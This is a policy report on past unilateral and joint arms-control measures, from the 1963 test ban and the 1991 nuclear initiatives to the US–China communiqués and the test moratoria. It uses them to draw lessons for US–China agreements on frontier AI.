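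Leaving out underground tests made the treaty possible. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev had offered two or three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. According to the official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), the negotiators excluded underground tests because they could make no further progress on them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. After the signing, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections and maintained that each country's own seismic equipment would be enough to verify a complete ban. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

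Kennedy still faced a ratification debate after his unilateral step, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. At most, the step kept the atmosphere free of tests during the negotiations and gave Moscow some evidence that he wanted a ban.

### The production cuts of April 1964

The two governments' next exchange did not involve a treaty. It concerned plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons. By 1963, American officials thought the United States was producing too much of both. That July, *American Arsenal*, a newspaper story in the archive Papers Past, reported that a senior Defense Department official had said the government might cut $1 billion from its annual weapons-production budget of $1.8 billion. The administration had also considered proposing in Moscow that both countries close some of their plants. The disclosure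 must have weakened its bargaining position, since the Soviet Union had little reason to offer anything in return for closures that Washington wanted anyway.

In January 1964 Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy two months earlier, announced that the United States would produce 25% less enriched uranium and close four plutonium reactors, and he challenged other countries to do the same. He then tried to bring Khrushchev into a second round of cuts. The US State Department's document collection *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a February draft of a message to Khrushchev that proposed inspections of some of the closed plants, as Johnson had already offered for one American reactor. The message he sent was less direct about inspections. On 9 March he proposed a joint announcement, and Khrushchev took more than five weeks to answer.

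The messages that followed show unusually clearly how two governments arrange coordinated unilateral pledges. On 17 April Johnson wrote that he would make a statement in three days and asked whether he could refer to parallel Soviet action. Khrushchev agreed in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*. He promised a Soviet declaration on the same day as Johnson's statement, mentioning that he had heard from Johnson and from Alec Douglas-Home, by then the British prime minister. But he insisted on setting the size of the Soviet cuts himself, taking account of what all the NATO countries produced, and complained that he knew nothing of France's plans. He was willing to announce that he had stopped building two large plutonium reactors, but would not give a figure for uranium.

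On 20 April Johnson told an Associated Press lunch in New York that he had ordered a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years. With earlier reductions, this would lower American production of enriched uranium by 40% and of plutonium by 20%. Khrushchev published a statement in Moscow. Douglas-Home said that Britain was gradually ending its production of plutonium for weapons.

Johnson departed from his prepared text to say that Khrushchev was making "definite commitments", according to a press report that Real Time 1960s reposts as *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*. Khrushchev's commitment on the two reactors was definite, but on uranium he had promised only a reduction of unstated size. Johnson (1964) counted the cuts among the first steps towards disarmament in his *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, whereas Khrushchev had told him privately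 that they were useful but "not a disarmament measure".

Only the American cuts are well documented. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and closed most of its plutonium reactors over the next seven years. The announcements did not provide for inspections of Soviet plants, and according to the press report, nobody knew how much the Soviet cut would reduce total output. The Soviet Union went on enriching uranium for weapons until the late 1980s. This was consistent with Khrushchev's promise to make less, since he had never specified how much less.

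Washington could accept this vagueness because it wanted to cut production whatever Moscow did. Later that month Johnson called the materials "unneeded". He also tried to reassure the armed forces. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcements records that on the day of the speech the White House released a letter on its progress with the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended to accompany the test ban. Two days later Johnson's advisers told him that Congress had generally received the cuts well.

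### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment" and the rival explanations

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a real-world test of GRIT. Kennedy moved first, Moscow reciprocated, and the exchange grew from speeches and radio broadcasts to a treaty. Etzioni thought the early steps mattered for their psychological effect, because they changed little militarily but eased tension enough to permit an agreement that diplomats had failed to reach for years.

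Etzioni thought that progress slowed that autumn because Washington stopped taking initiatives. Officials worried that public hopes were rising too high, allies (especially West Germany) objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* agrees with him that the strategy worked, but notes that he missed the initiatives that continued under Johnson. It credits the strategy with reciprocal cuts in bomb-material production, defence budgets and troops in Central Europe.

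An essay in The New York Review of Books gives Kennedy's gestures much less credit. It attributes the test ban largely to two extraordinary circumstances: the Cuban missile crisis had shocked both governments by bringing them to the brink of nuclear war, and Khrushchev was politically desperate. He needed to escape the expense of the arms race and raise Soviet living standards if his break with Stalinism was to survive.

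The missile crisis surely made both leaders more willing to compromise, but it does not explain the timing very well. Soviet propaganda on disarmament became harsher between March and May 1963, some months after the crisis, and then more restrained from June to October. If fear of war had been enough, the propaganda should have softened sooner.

The split between the Soviet Union and China fits the dates better. China opposed Soviet accommodation with Washington, and by the summer of 1963 the two communist parties were denouncing each other in public. Their delegations met in Moscow in July and failed to settle the quarrel, while test-ban negotiators were finishing their work in the same city. With the alliance already broken, Khrushchev lost little by offending Beijing and had more reason to calm relations with the West. The Chinese leadership saw a connection too, and after the announcements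 of April 1964 it accused the United States of siding with Khrushchev in the dispute.

Kennedy's speech did not cause the talks, because the three leaders had agreed to hold them before he gave it. Khrushchev became willing to accept a partial test ban afterwards, but the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet split and Kennedy's gestures could each have contributed to that. Their effects cannot be separated using a single case in which they all occurred within the same few months.

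Khrushchev's message of April 1964 is better evidence that reciprocity mattered to him. He wrote that the two governments had taken practical steps "as a matter of mutual example", and he wanted to use the same method elsewhere. If the United States reduced the forces it permanently stationed in West Germany, he would reduce Soviet forces in East Germany, provided the West German army did not grow to make up the difference. His colleagues removed him from power six months later.

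### Why Bush did not negotiate in 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup. The Soviet republics began to declare independence while the armed forces still had nuclear weapons in several of them. The figure in the title of the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) covers only strategic (long-range) warheads. Tactical weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, worried US officials more in some respects because they were smaller and more widely scattered.

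Negotiating a treaty would have been too slow. START, the treaty on strategic weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed that July, had taken nine years, and Gorbachev might be out of office within months. Verification would also have been harder than under START, whose inspectors could count large missiles and bombers. To verify a limit on nuclear artillery shells, inspectors would have had to look inside storage sites that both armies kept secret. Bush also had little use for many of the American weapons. Now that Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, short-range missiles in western Germany could reach only targets in Germany and its newly independent neighbours.

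Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives in a televised speech on 27 September. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that the Soviet Union and the closest American allies learned of them only hours beforehand, and only at the most senior level. Bush sent letters that morning and then telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. He asked for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed consultation. In 1964, by contrast, Johnson's advisers had waited weeks to hear whether Khrushchev would take part.

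Bush nevertheless had some idea of what Moscow might accept. According to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush said the United States would carry out its main cuts whatever the Soviet response, and invited Gorbachev to "go down this road with us". Koch notes that Bush required reciprocity only for further talks and for a formal agreement on strategic weapons. That agreement became START II, which was signed in 1993 but never entered into force.

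### What the three presidents promised

Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October, eight days after the American speech, to describe cuts that matched and in some cases exceeded the American ones, according to History News Network's summary of the declassified documents. He announced them on television the same day. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December, Yeltsin's government took responsibility for the Soviet pledges. Yeltsin confirmed and enlarged them on 29 January 1992.

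| Tactical nuclear weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all artillery shells (about 1,300) and short-range missile warheads (about 850) | Destroy all artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | Stop making these weapons and destroy the stockpile |
| Ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all; destroy many and store the rest centrally | Remove all; destroy some and store the rest centrally | Destroy one third of sea-based weapons |
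| Air defence | No pledge | Withdraw warheads to central bases and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Other aircraft | No pledge | Withdraw bombs and missiles if the United States does so | Destroy half |

Bush also took American strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. Gorbachev said he would take 503 long-range missiles off alert and reduce the Soviet Union's strategic warheads to 5,000, as START counted them, instead of the 6,000 the treaty allowed. *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), an American intelligence paper hosted by The Black Vault, noted that the 503 included some missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated.

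Gorbachev went beyond the subjects Bush had raised. A document in the papers of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev lists a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing and a plan to cut the armed forces by 700,000 people over five years. It also describes a committee to supervise the unilateral measures, with members from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Bush announced a second round on 28 January 1992, limiting the B-2 bomber fleet to 20 aircraft and cancelling a new small long-range missile. Yeltsin replied the next day.

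The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that Moscow would destroy almost 75% of its tactical warheads if it carried out Gorbachev's promises. The agency doubted that he could do so and expected him to ask for American help. It also suspected that he had responded so quickly and broadly because he needed to reassert his leadership after the coup attempt. If so, his domestic weakness helped the exchange, since he gained more from publicly matching Bush than from holding out for better terms.

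Both sides carried out much of what they promised. By May 1992 Russia had withdrawn all tactical nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the United States had completed its withdrawals. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service and calls them the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

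### Promises that nobody could check

Because the presidents made their pledges in speeches, no text defined which weapons were covered or what "eliminating" a warhead meant. Later contacts did little to settle either question. Neither government had a right to inspect the other's storage sites, so Washington had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to judge whether Russia had kept its word. American funding for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons brought the two countries' specialists together from 1992, but it did not give the United States a full count of Russian tactical warheads.

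Doubts grew as relations worsened. In 2004 and 2006 Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, publicly complained that Russia was falling short of its pledges. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that Moscow was reconsidering some of them and might not carry out all of them. The main dispute was over the ground forces' nuclear warheads, which Gorbachev and Yeltsin had both promised to destroy. Russian officers said repeatedly that their missile troops still trained for nuclear strikes, and Russia deployed a new short-range missile, the Iskander, that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

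In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia was not keeping all its commitments and no longer felt bound to eliminate its ground forces' nuclear warheads. It accepted that Russia had moved its warheads to fewer sites and had probably made the overall reductions it claimed. Russia said in 2018 that these reductions came to 75% and that the rest of its tactical weapons were in central storage. It denied abandoning the initiatives, which it said were still relevant though not legally binding.

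American assessments since then have not settled the matter. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that a later assessment found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) only referred readers to a separate report on tactical weapons, and the 2025 edition had no chapter on the initiatives.

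Even a firm finding against Russia would have had limited consequences. The State Department can find only "non-adherence" to a political commitment, not a violation with legal remedies. The United States could have responded by reversing its own cuts, as in any reciprocal measure, but for many years it had no military reason to rebuild nuclear artillery, so threatening to rebuild it would have had little credibility. The American pledges are also reversible. Congress has since required the Pentagon to develop a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, and deploying it would undo one of Bush's withdrawals.

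The initiatives still compare well with the realistic alternative, a treaty with inspections. Russia did a great deal in return, though it kept some weapons it had promised to destroy. A treaty might have produced a more complete result. But Washington's main concern in 1991 was that someone would steal or seize a warhead during the Soviet collapse, and a treaty would probably have come after that danger had passed.

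### Conditions that may not recur

Both exchanges followed events that made delay look dangerous. In 1963 the two countries had recently come close to nuclear war. In 1991 the Soviet Union was disintegrating, and the United States feared its weakness more than its strength. Gorbachev needed American goodwill and the money that disarmament would save. The Chinese government today is under no comparable pressure to accept an American initiative.

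The weapons and materials were also largely surplus. Johnson cut production of material the United States did not need, and Bush gave up short-range weapons that had lost most of their purpose in Europe. Each country kept thousands of strategic warheads, so it could tolerate some cheating without becoming vulnerable. This is why it did little damage that the Soviet promise on uranium in 1964 was vague, or that no one could be certain Russia had destroyed its warheads. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would apply to the systems that each country most wants to build.

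Finally, the leaders controlled what they were cutting. American and Soviet government agencies owned the reactors and enrichment plants. In 1991 the Pentagon turned Bush's speech into orders to military commanders, and the State Council, then the highest Soviet executive body, approved Gorbachev's programme. A president could give a similar order about AI in American nuclear command systems, because the armed forces operate them. But private companies own the leading American AI models, and a president would need legal authority or the companies' consent to limit how they train them.

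## US–China joint texts of 1972, 1982 and 2014

The United States had only presidents' speeches to cite when it accused Russia of breaking the promises of 1991 and 1992. American and Chinese diplomats have more often argued over the wording of a single document. They produced joint texts in 1972 on opening relations, in 1982 on American arms sales to Taiwan, and in 2014 on climate change. None was a treaty, and the two governments published each one without agreeing on everything in it.

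### Recording disagreement in the Shanghai Communiqué

In October 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, went to Beijing to prepare for Nixon's visit the following February. The United States did not yet recognise China's communist government. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) describes how Kissinger wanted a communiqué that stressed agreement and passed over disagreements. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, thought such texts banal and untruthful, like Soviet communiqués, and wanted an honest account of the differences. The two men spent nearly ten hours on the text and went through seven drafts.

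Several of these drafts are in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*. In the Chinese draft of 24 October, Zhou's side set out its views on revolution, Vietnam, Korea and Japan, and left rows of dots where the Americans could add theirs. The published *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972) keeps this structure. In one paragraph, the Chinese side supports the struggles of oppressed peoples everywhere and calls on all foreign troops to go home. In the next, the American side promises to maintain its support for South Korea. The two governments then jointly state, among other things, that both wish to reduce the danger of military conflict and that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

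With this layout, neither government had to defend the other's opinions as its own, and readers could tell which sentences both had accepted. The vague Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed three months later did not separate shared positions from each side's own.

Kissinger and Qiao Guanhua, a Chinese vice foreign minister, read the final text aloud to each other, sentence by sentence, in Shanghai on 27 February. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), Kissinger asked for a colon after "the Chinese side stated" to make clear whose paragraph followed. He also told Qiao that the document set a direction and that neither country could invoke it against the other as a binding obligation, and Qiao agreed that it was "only a direction".

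### What "acknowledges" allowed

Taiwan was the hardest subject because the United States still recognised the government in Taipei and had a defence treaty with it. The American statement on the island changed across the drafts.

| Version | The American position on Taiwan |
|---|---|
| US draft, 22 October 1971 | Acknowledges that all Chinese on both sides of the strait maintain there is one China; takes note of this; will support a fair and peaceful resolution of Taiwan's "ultimate relationship" to the mainland |
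| Chinese draft, 24 October 1971 | Acknowledges the same; will encourage the Chinese to settle this "internal question" peacefully; will not support separating Taiwan from China; will withdraw its forces from the island after it leaves Indochina |
| Published text, February 1972 | Acknowledges the same, and that they maintain Taiwan is part of China; does not challenge this; has an interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves; aims ultimately to withdraw all its forces, and will reduce them as tension in the area diminishes |

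A government can acknowledge that others hold a view without sharing it. In 1972 Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the government of all China, so the sentence described a position they shared, and Washington could publish it without choosing between them. Beijing got a public statement that the United States would not challenge its claim that there was one China. Beijing gave up the American promise not to support Taiwan's separation, along with the phrase "internal question". Washington gave up the words "ultimate relationship", which had implied that Taiwan's connection to the mainland was still unsettled.

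The last American troops left Taiwan in 1979, when Washington moved its recognition to Beijing. In the communiqué announcing the change, the United States again "acknowledges" the Chinese position, but the Chinese translators replaced the 1972 verb *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware of", with *chengren*, which can also mean "admits" or "recognises". Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist on the White House staff, warned of the problem in a memorandum published as *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979). Officials in Washington had not seen the Chinese version during the hectic final days of negotiation. Oksenberg proposed telling any critics who noticed that both governments had worked from the English, that the United States had signed nothing, and that British communiqués with China used the same Chinese verb.

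Both governments also had to manage how they presented the text. Kissinger expected serious trouble at home and asked Qiao to keep Chinese propaganda from portraying the communiqué as an American defeat. The two sides had written that international disputes "should" be settled without force, and Beijing did not consider Taiwan an international dispute. Kissinger asked in particular that Beijing not publicise its analysis of the word "should". He warned that he would have to tell reporters that the American commitment to defend Taiwan still stood, but promised to answer that question only once.

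Nixon and Kissinger kept the secretary of state, William Rogers, out of the drafting of the 1972 communiqué. According to PBS, Rogers's officials objected as soon as they saw the text, because it named every American treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan. The published version mentions no defence treaties. Kissinger told Qiao that he would exaggerate the bureaucracy's part in the drafting when he spoke to the press, so that the whole government would feel committed to the result.

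### The 1982 promise on arms sales

The 1979 communiqué left open whether the United States could keep arming Taiwan. Congress responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to providing Taiwan with the means to defend itself. Beijing raised the subject again in 1981, and Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, demanded that the arms sales end within a fixed period. The two governments issued a joint text on 17 August 1982, after about ten months of talks.

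In the sixth paragraph of the *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*, published by the American Institute in Taiwan, the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan. It said the sales would not exceed, in quantity or quality, those of the years since 1979, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". The communique did not set the end date Deng had sought or define "a final resolution".

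The United States made these promises "having in mind" earlier paragraphs of the same text, in which China described peaceful reunification with Taiwan as its fundamental policy. American officials read this phrase as making the promises conditional on that policy. But China also stated in the text that Taiwan was its internal affair, and the United States said it had no intention of interfering in China's internal affairs. On the Chinese reading, Beijing had described its own policy and promised nothing in return for fewer arms sales.

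Reagan meanwhile reassured Taipei. In July he sent talking points to James Lilley, who headed the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US mission there. Lilley delivered them to Taiwan's president on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), more than a month before the communiqué appeared. They became known as the Six Assurances:

- The United States had not agreed to a date for ending arms sales.
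- It had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.
- It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing.
- It had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act.
- Its position on sovereignty over Taiwan had not changed.
- It would not press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

In the cables, which the American Institute in Taiwan later published, American officials also explained that the promise would restrict them little at first, because the ceiling would allow more sales than the United States had made in the previous 18 months. Any understanding on arms sales would lapse if China became more hostile to Taiwan. When Taipei asked to make the assurances public, Washington agreed but told it not to link them to Reagan.

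On the day the communiqué came out, Reagan wrote in a memorandum to the secretaries of state and defence that American willingness to reduce arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He added that the United States would maintain Taiwan's defensive strength relative to China's. Under that standard, if China doubled its air force, the United States would need to supply Taiwan with more weapons, even though the communiqué would still call for fewer.

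Reagan had in effect turned the American half of a joint text into a reciprocal unilateral measure, which he would carry out only while China behaved peacefully. As Schelling had warned, such a condition works only if the other side recognises it. Reagan claimed that the talks had been based on a clear understanding of the link. Beijing has never accepted that claim, and the wording it agreed to was much weaker than "conditioned absolutely".

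### Forty years of citing the text

China has invoked the communiqué against American arms sales ever since. In 1992 George H. W. Bush approved the sale to Taiwan of 150 F-16 fighters, which were plainly better than the aircraft Taiwan had bought around 1982, and Beijing protested that he had broken the promise. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration declassified Reagan's memorandum in 2019 to emphasise the link between arms sales and Chinese conduct. The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that the memorandum was "totally wrong and invalid", as Zhang (2019) reported in *37-year-old US memo on arms sales to Taiwan*.

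The argument resumed in 2026. Trump had approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest ever, and had yet to decide on a second, worth about $14 billion, when he discussed the sales with Xi in Beijing in May. AP's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that he had "heard him out" on Taiwan and that the 1982 assurances had come up. Some analysts thought the conversation might violate the assurance about not consulting Beijing. Sim (2026) reported in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* that Michael DeSombre, a senior US diplomat, confirmed in June that the Six Assurances still stood but gave no timetable for the sale.

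According to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping may press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales*, people briefed on preparations for Xi's September visit to Washington told Reuters that he would probably use the 1982 text to press Trump to stop arms sales to Taiwan, possibly at the US National Archives. China's foreign ministry called respect for the communiqués a "necessary precondition" for stable relations. After the summit, the US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that Trump had not changed US policy on Taiwan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

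Each government has a fair complaint. A record arms package is hard to reconcile with a promise to reduce sales gradually, unless that promise depends on China's conduct. If it does, China has weakened its own case, because its forces now operate around Taiwan almost daily and have fired live missiles in exercises. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the promise is conditional. The communiqué has not reduced arms sales as Beijing hoped, but it has made American presidents explain each sale they approve.

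### Two national targets in one climate text

The climate announcement of 2014 dealt with a subject on which both countries wanted other governments to act. In February that year they agreed, in the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. Nine months later Obama and Xi stood together in Beijing and presented two targets in the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014):

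- The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28%.
- China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to make best efforts to peak earlier. It also intended to get around 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

These were coordinated unilateral pledges inside a joint text. Each country chose its own target and how to measure it. The United States pledged a cut from a known level, while China gave a date for its emissions peak but no limit on its height. Neither pledge depended on the other. The order of names also accommodated both governments, since the Chinese version, which China Daily printed in *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014), put the People's Republic first.

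The targets were substantial on paper. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* estimated that the United States would have to double its annual rate of emissions reduction, and that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission generating capacity, more than that of all its existing coal plants. China had also never before agreed to a peak in its emissions. Its agreement mattered because opponents of climate action in the United States had argued since the 1990s that American cuts were pointless while China accepted no limits.

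Obama and Xi said they hoped to prompt other countries to announce targets by early 2015. They also said in their announcement that the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries must do more, should apply "in light of different national circumstances". Rich and poor countries had long disputed the principle, and the added phrase allowed a country's obligations to change as it grew richer. Negotiators put almost the same phrase into the Paris Agreement of December 2015, which likewise has each country set its own target. The United States and China formally joined the agreement together in September 2016, and it entered into force two months later.

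The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called this joint leadership a major contributor to the Paris deal. The administration was judging its own work, however, and other governments had already begun to act. The European Union had pledged a 40% cut a month before the Beijing announcement, and UN negotiators had asked countries for national contributions in 2013. Still, the two largest emitters could have blocked a deal, and their agreement on the disputed principle gave other governments a formula that both countries were known to accept.

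American participation proved much less durable. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Trump also dismantled the regulations that Obama had counted on to meet his emissions target. No other country left the agreement after the first American withdrawal. China strengthened its pledge in 2020, just before that withdrawal took effect, by promising that its emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Xi could do this without seeming to reward Washington because his target had never been conditional on Obama's.

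### What the shared wording was worth

A joint text is most valuable to the government that receives a promise. If Reagan had announced the arms-sales policy alone, he could have included his condition, and any later president could have reworded the policy. Because China had negotiated the joint text, he had to put the condition in a separate memorandum, and Xi can still quote the American promise without the condition. A government that wants restraint from its rival on AI therefore has good reason to insist on a joint text, as does the rival to offer its own statement instead.

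Joint drafting also makes it harder for governments to overlook their disagreements. Zhou left blanks that the Americans had to fill with a position on each subject, and Deng learned during the talks that Reagan would not accept an end date. In separate statements on AI, both governments could endorse "human control" without asking what the other meant. In a joint text modelled on the Shanghai Communiqué, each could define the term, and the two could then list the few rules that hold under both definitions.

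Negotiators can build on wording that already exists. In a memorandum to Nixon, Scowcroft (1973) reported that Kissinger and the Chinese had agreed on a new communiqué that was based on the Shanghai text but extended its opposition to hegemony from the Asia-Pacific to the whole world. Obama and Xi built their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) on their announcement of the year before. Even a modest first AI text could give later negotiators accepted language to extend.

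However, drafting took four months in 1971–72, about ten in 1981–82 and nine in 2014, and the two sides reached agreement in 1982 partly by leaving their main dispute unresolved. Domestic criticism is a smaller drawback than it first appears. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, denounced the 2014 climate deal as an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014), but he was attacking the American emissions target, and could have done so just as easily if Obama had announced it alone.

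Delay and vagueness would do more damage in a text about frontier AI. The 1982 ceiling was based on the quality of weapons sold in "recent years", and within a decade the two countries were arguing about better aircraft. AI models improve much faster than fighter aircraft, so a ceiling tied to current models could be out of date before negotiators finished the text.

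## Test moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite weapons

A promise to stop an activity altogether sets no ceiling that can become outdated. The United States and China have each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing, a suspension that each country can end by itself. Neither has openly broken its moratorium since 1996. In April 2022 the United States also promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests and invited other countries to make the same promise, but China has not done so.

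### How the nuclear moratoria began

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, underground in Nevada. That autumn Congress passed a nine-month halt to testing, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed. The same law banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, so the halt was a reciprocal unilateral measure with an explicit condition for resuming tests. It covered all nuclear tests, whereas Kennedy's 1963 halt had covered only those in the atmosphere.

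China did not reciprocate at first. Clinton extended the US moratorium in July 1993 and warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations, but the United States did not resume testing, and China carried out six more tests over the next three years. On 29 July 1996, the day of its last test, China announced that it would suspend testing from the next day. By then, negotiators in Geneva had almost finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Both countries signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the anniversary of China's suspension with a defence of the country's record.

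China seems to have stopped testing once it had what it needed, since outside experts think it used its last tests to develop smaller warheads for mobile missiles. Clinton's patience probably helped keep the negotiations alive, but it may therefore be weaker support than it appears for Osgood's rule that a state should keep holding back when its rival does not respond. Gorbachev's patience achieved less. He suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and resumed them a year and a half later, after the United States, which still had weapons it wanted to test, had carried on testing.

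On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day need to explode an old warhead to make sure the design still worked. China has not ratified the treaty either, and most observers think it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

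Both moratoria nonetheless continued. American scientists turned to computer simulations and laboratory experiments, and officials kept concluding that these were enough. According to a news story reposted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, Senator Jack Reed told a hearing in May 2026 that the weapons laboratories' directors had certified every year for 25 years that they had no technical need for explosive tests. China gave up more potential knowledge, since it had conducted 45 tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*) and the United States had conducted more than a thousand.

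### "Zero yield" and the limits of detection

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. During the negotiations, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) agreed on a zero-yield standard, under which the ban covers any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In such a reaction, each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. The standard permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives but the chain reaction dies out. TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* notes that the United States has continued these experiments since 1992.

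Zero yield is a qualitative limit of the sort Schelling recommended, with no numbers to argue over. But outsiders can barely tell whether a state is complying. A subcritical experiment and one that slightly exceeds the limit can both take place in a steel vessel inside a tunnel, and they look the same from a satellite.

The treaty's monitoring network was built to detect larger explosions. Its 307 certified facilities, out of a planned 337, pick up shocks in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), puts the threshold for identifying a test at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

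This threshold may be lower at a known test site, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past tests. Two specialists whom Liang cites thought this might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. But a country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, decoupling has reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt but would achieve a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock. A 400-ton explosion in a rock cavity would therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons. China's tests at Lop Nur, its site in the western region of Xinjiang, took place in granite and other rock.

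Small explosions are worth hiding only if they teach the tester something. The same National Academies report estimated what each size could offer.

| Size of explosion | What the tester could learn | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Just above a self-sustaining reaction | Safety of a warhead, some questions about computer codes, whether some simple fission designs work | Very low from a distance |
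| Up to 100 tons | Safety, and how to develop simple low-yield weapons | Below the network's general threshold, but possible at a known site |
| 100 to 1,000 tons | How to improve designs and prove compact weapons | Good above about 500 tons, unless the tester muffles the explosion |

Secret nuclear tests at the lowest yields would be hard to detect, but they would not let a country design an entirely new arsenal. Such tests matter more to a state with few past tests, such as China, than to one with a thousand.

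### The accusation about June 2020

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and defence secretary had not cleared up the confusion. Energy secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not include nuclear explosions, according to The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026). Beijing asked Washington to honour the test-ban treaty. Euronews' Arabic service (2025) cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that the United States would need two to three years to prepare an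 explosive test.

In Geneva the following February, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria. He accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it, and preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also complained that Russia had disregarded the promises of 1991 and 1992, and announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

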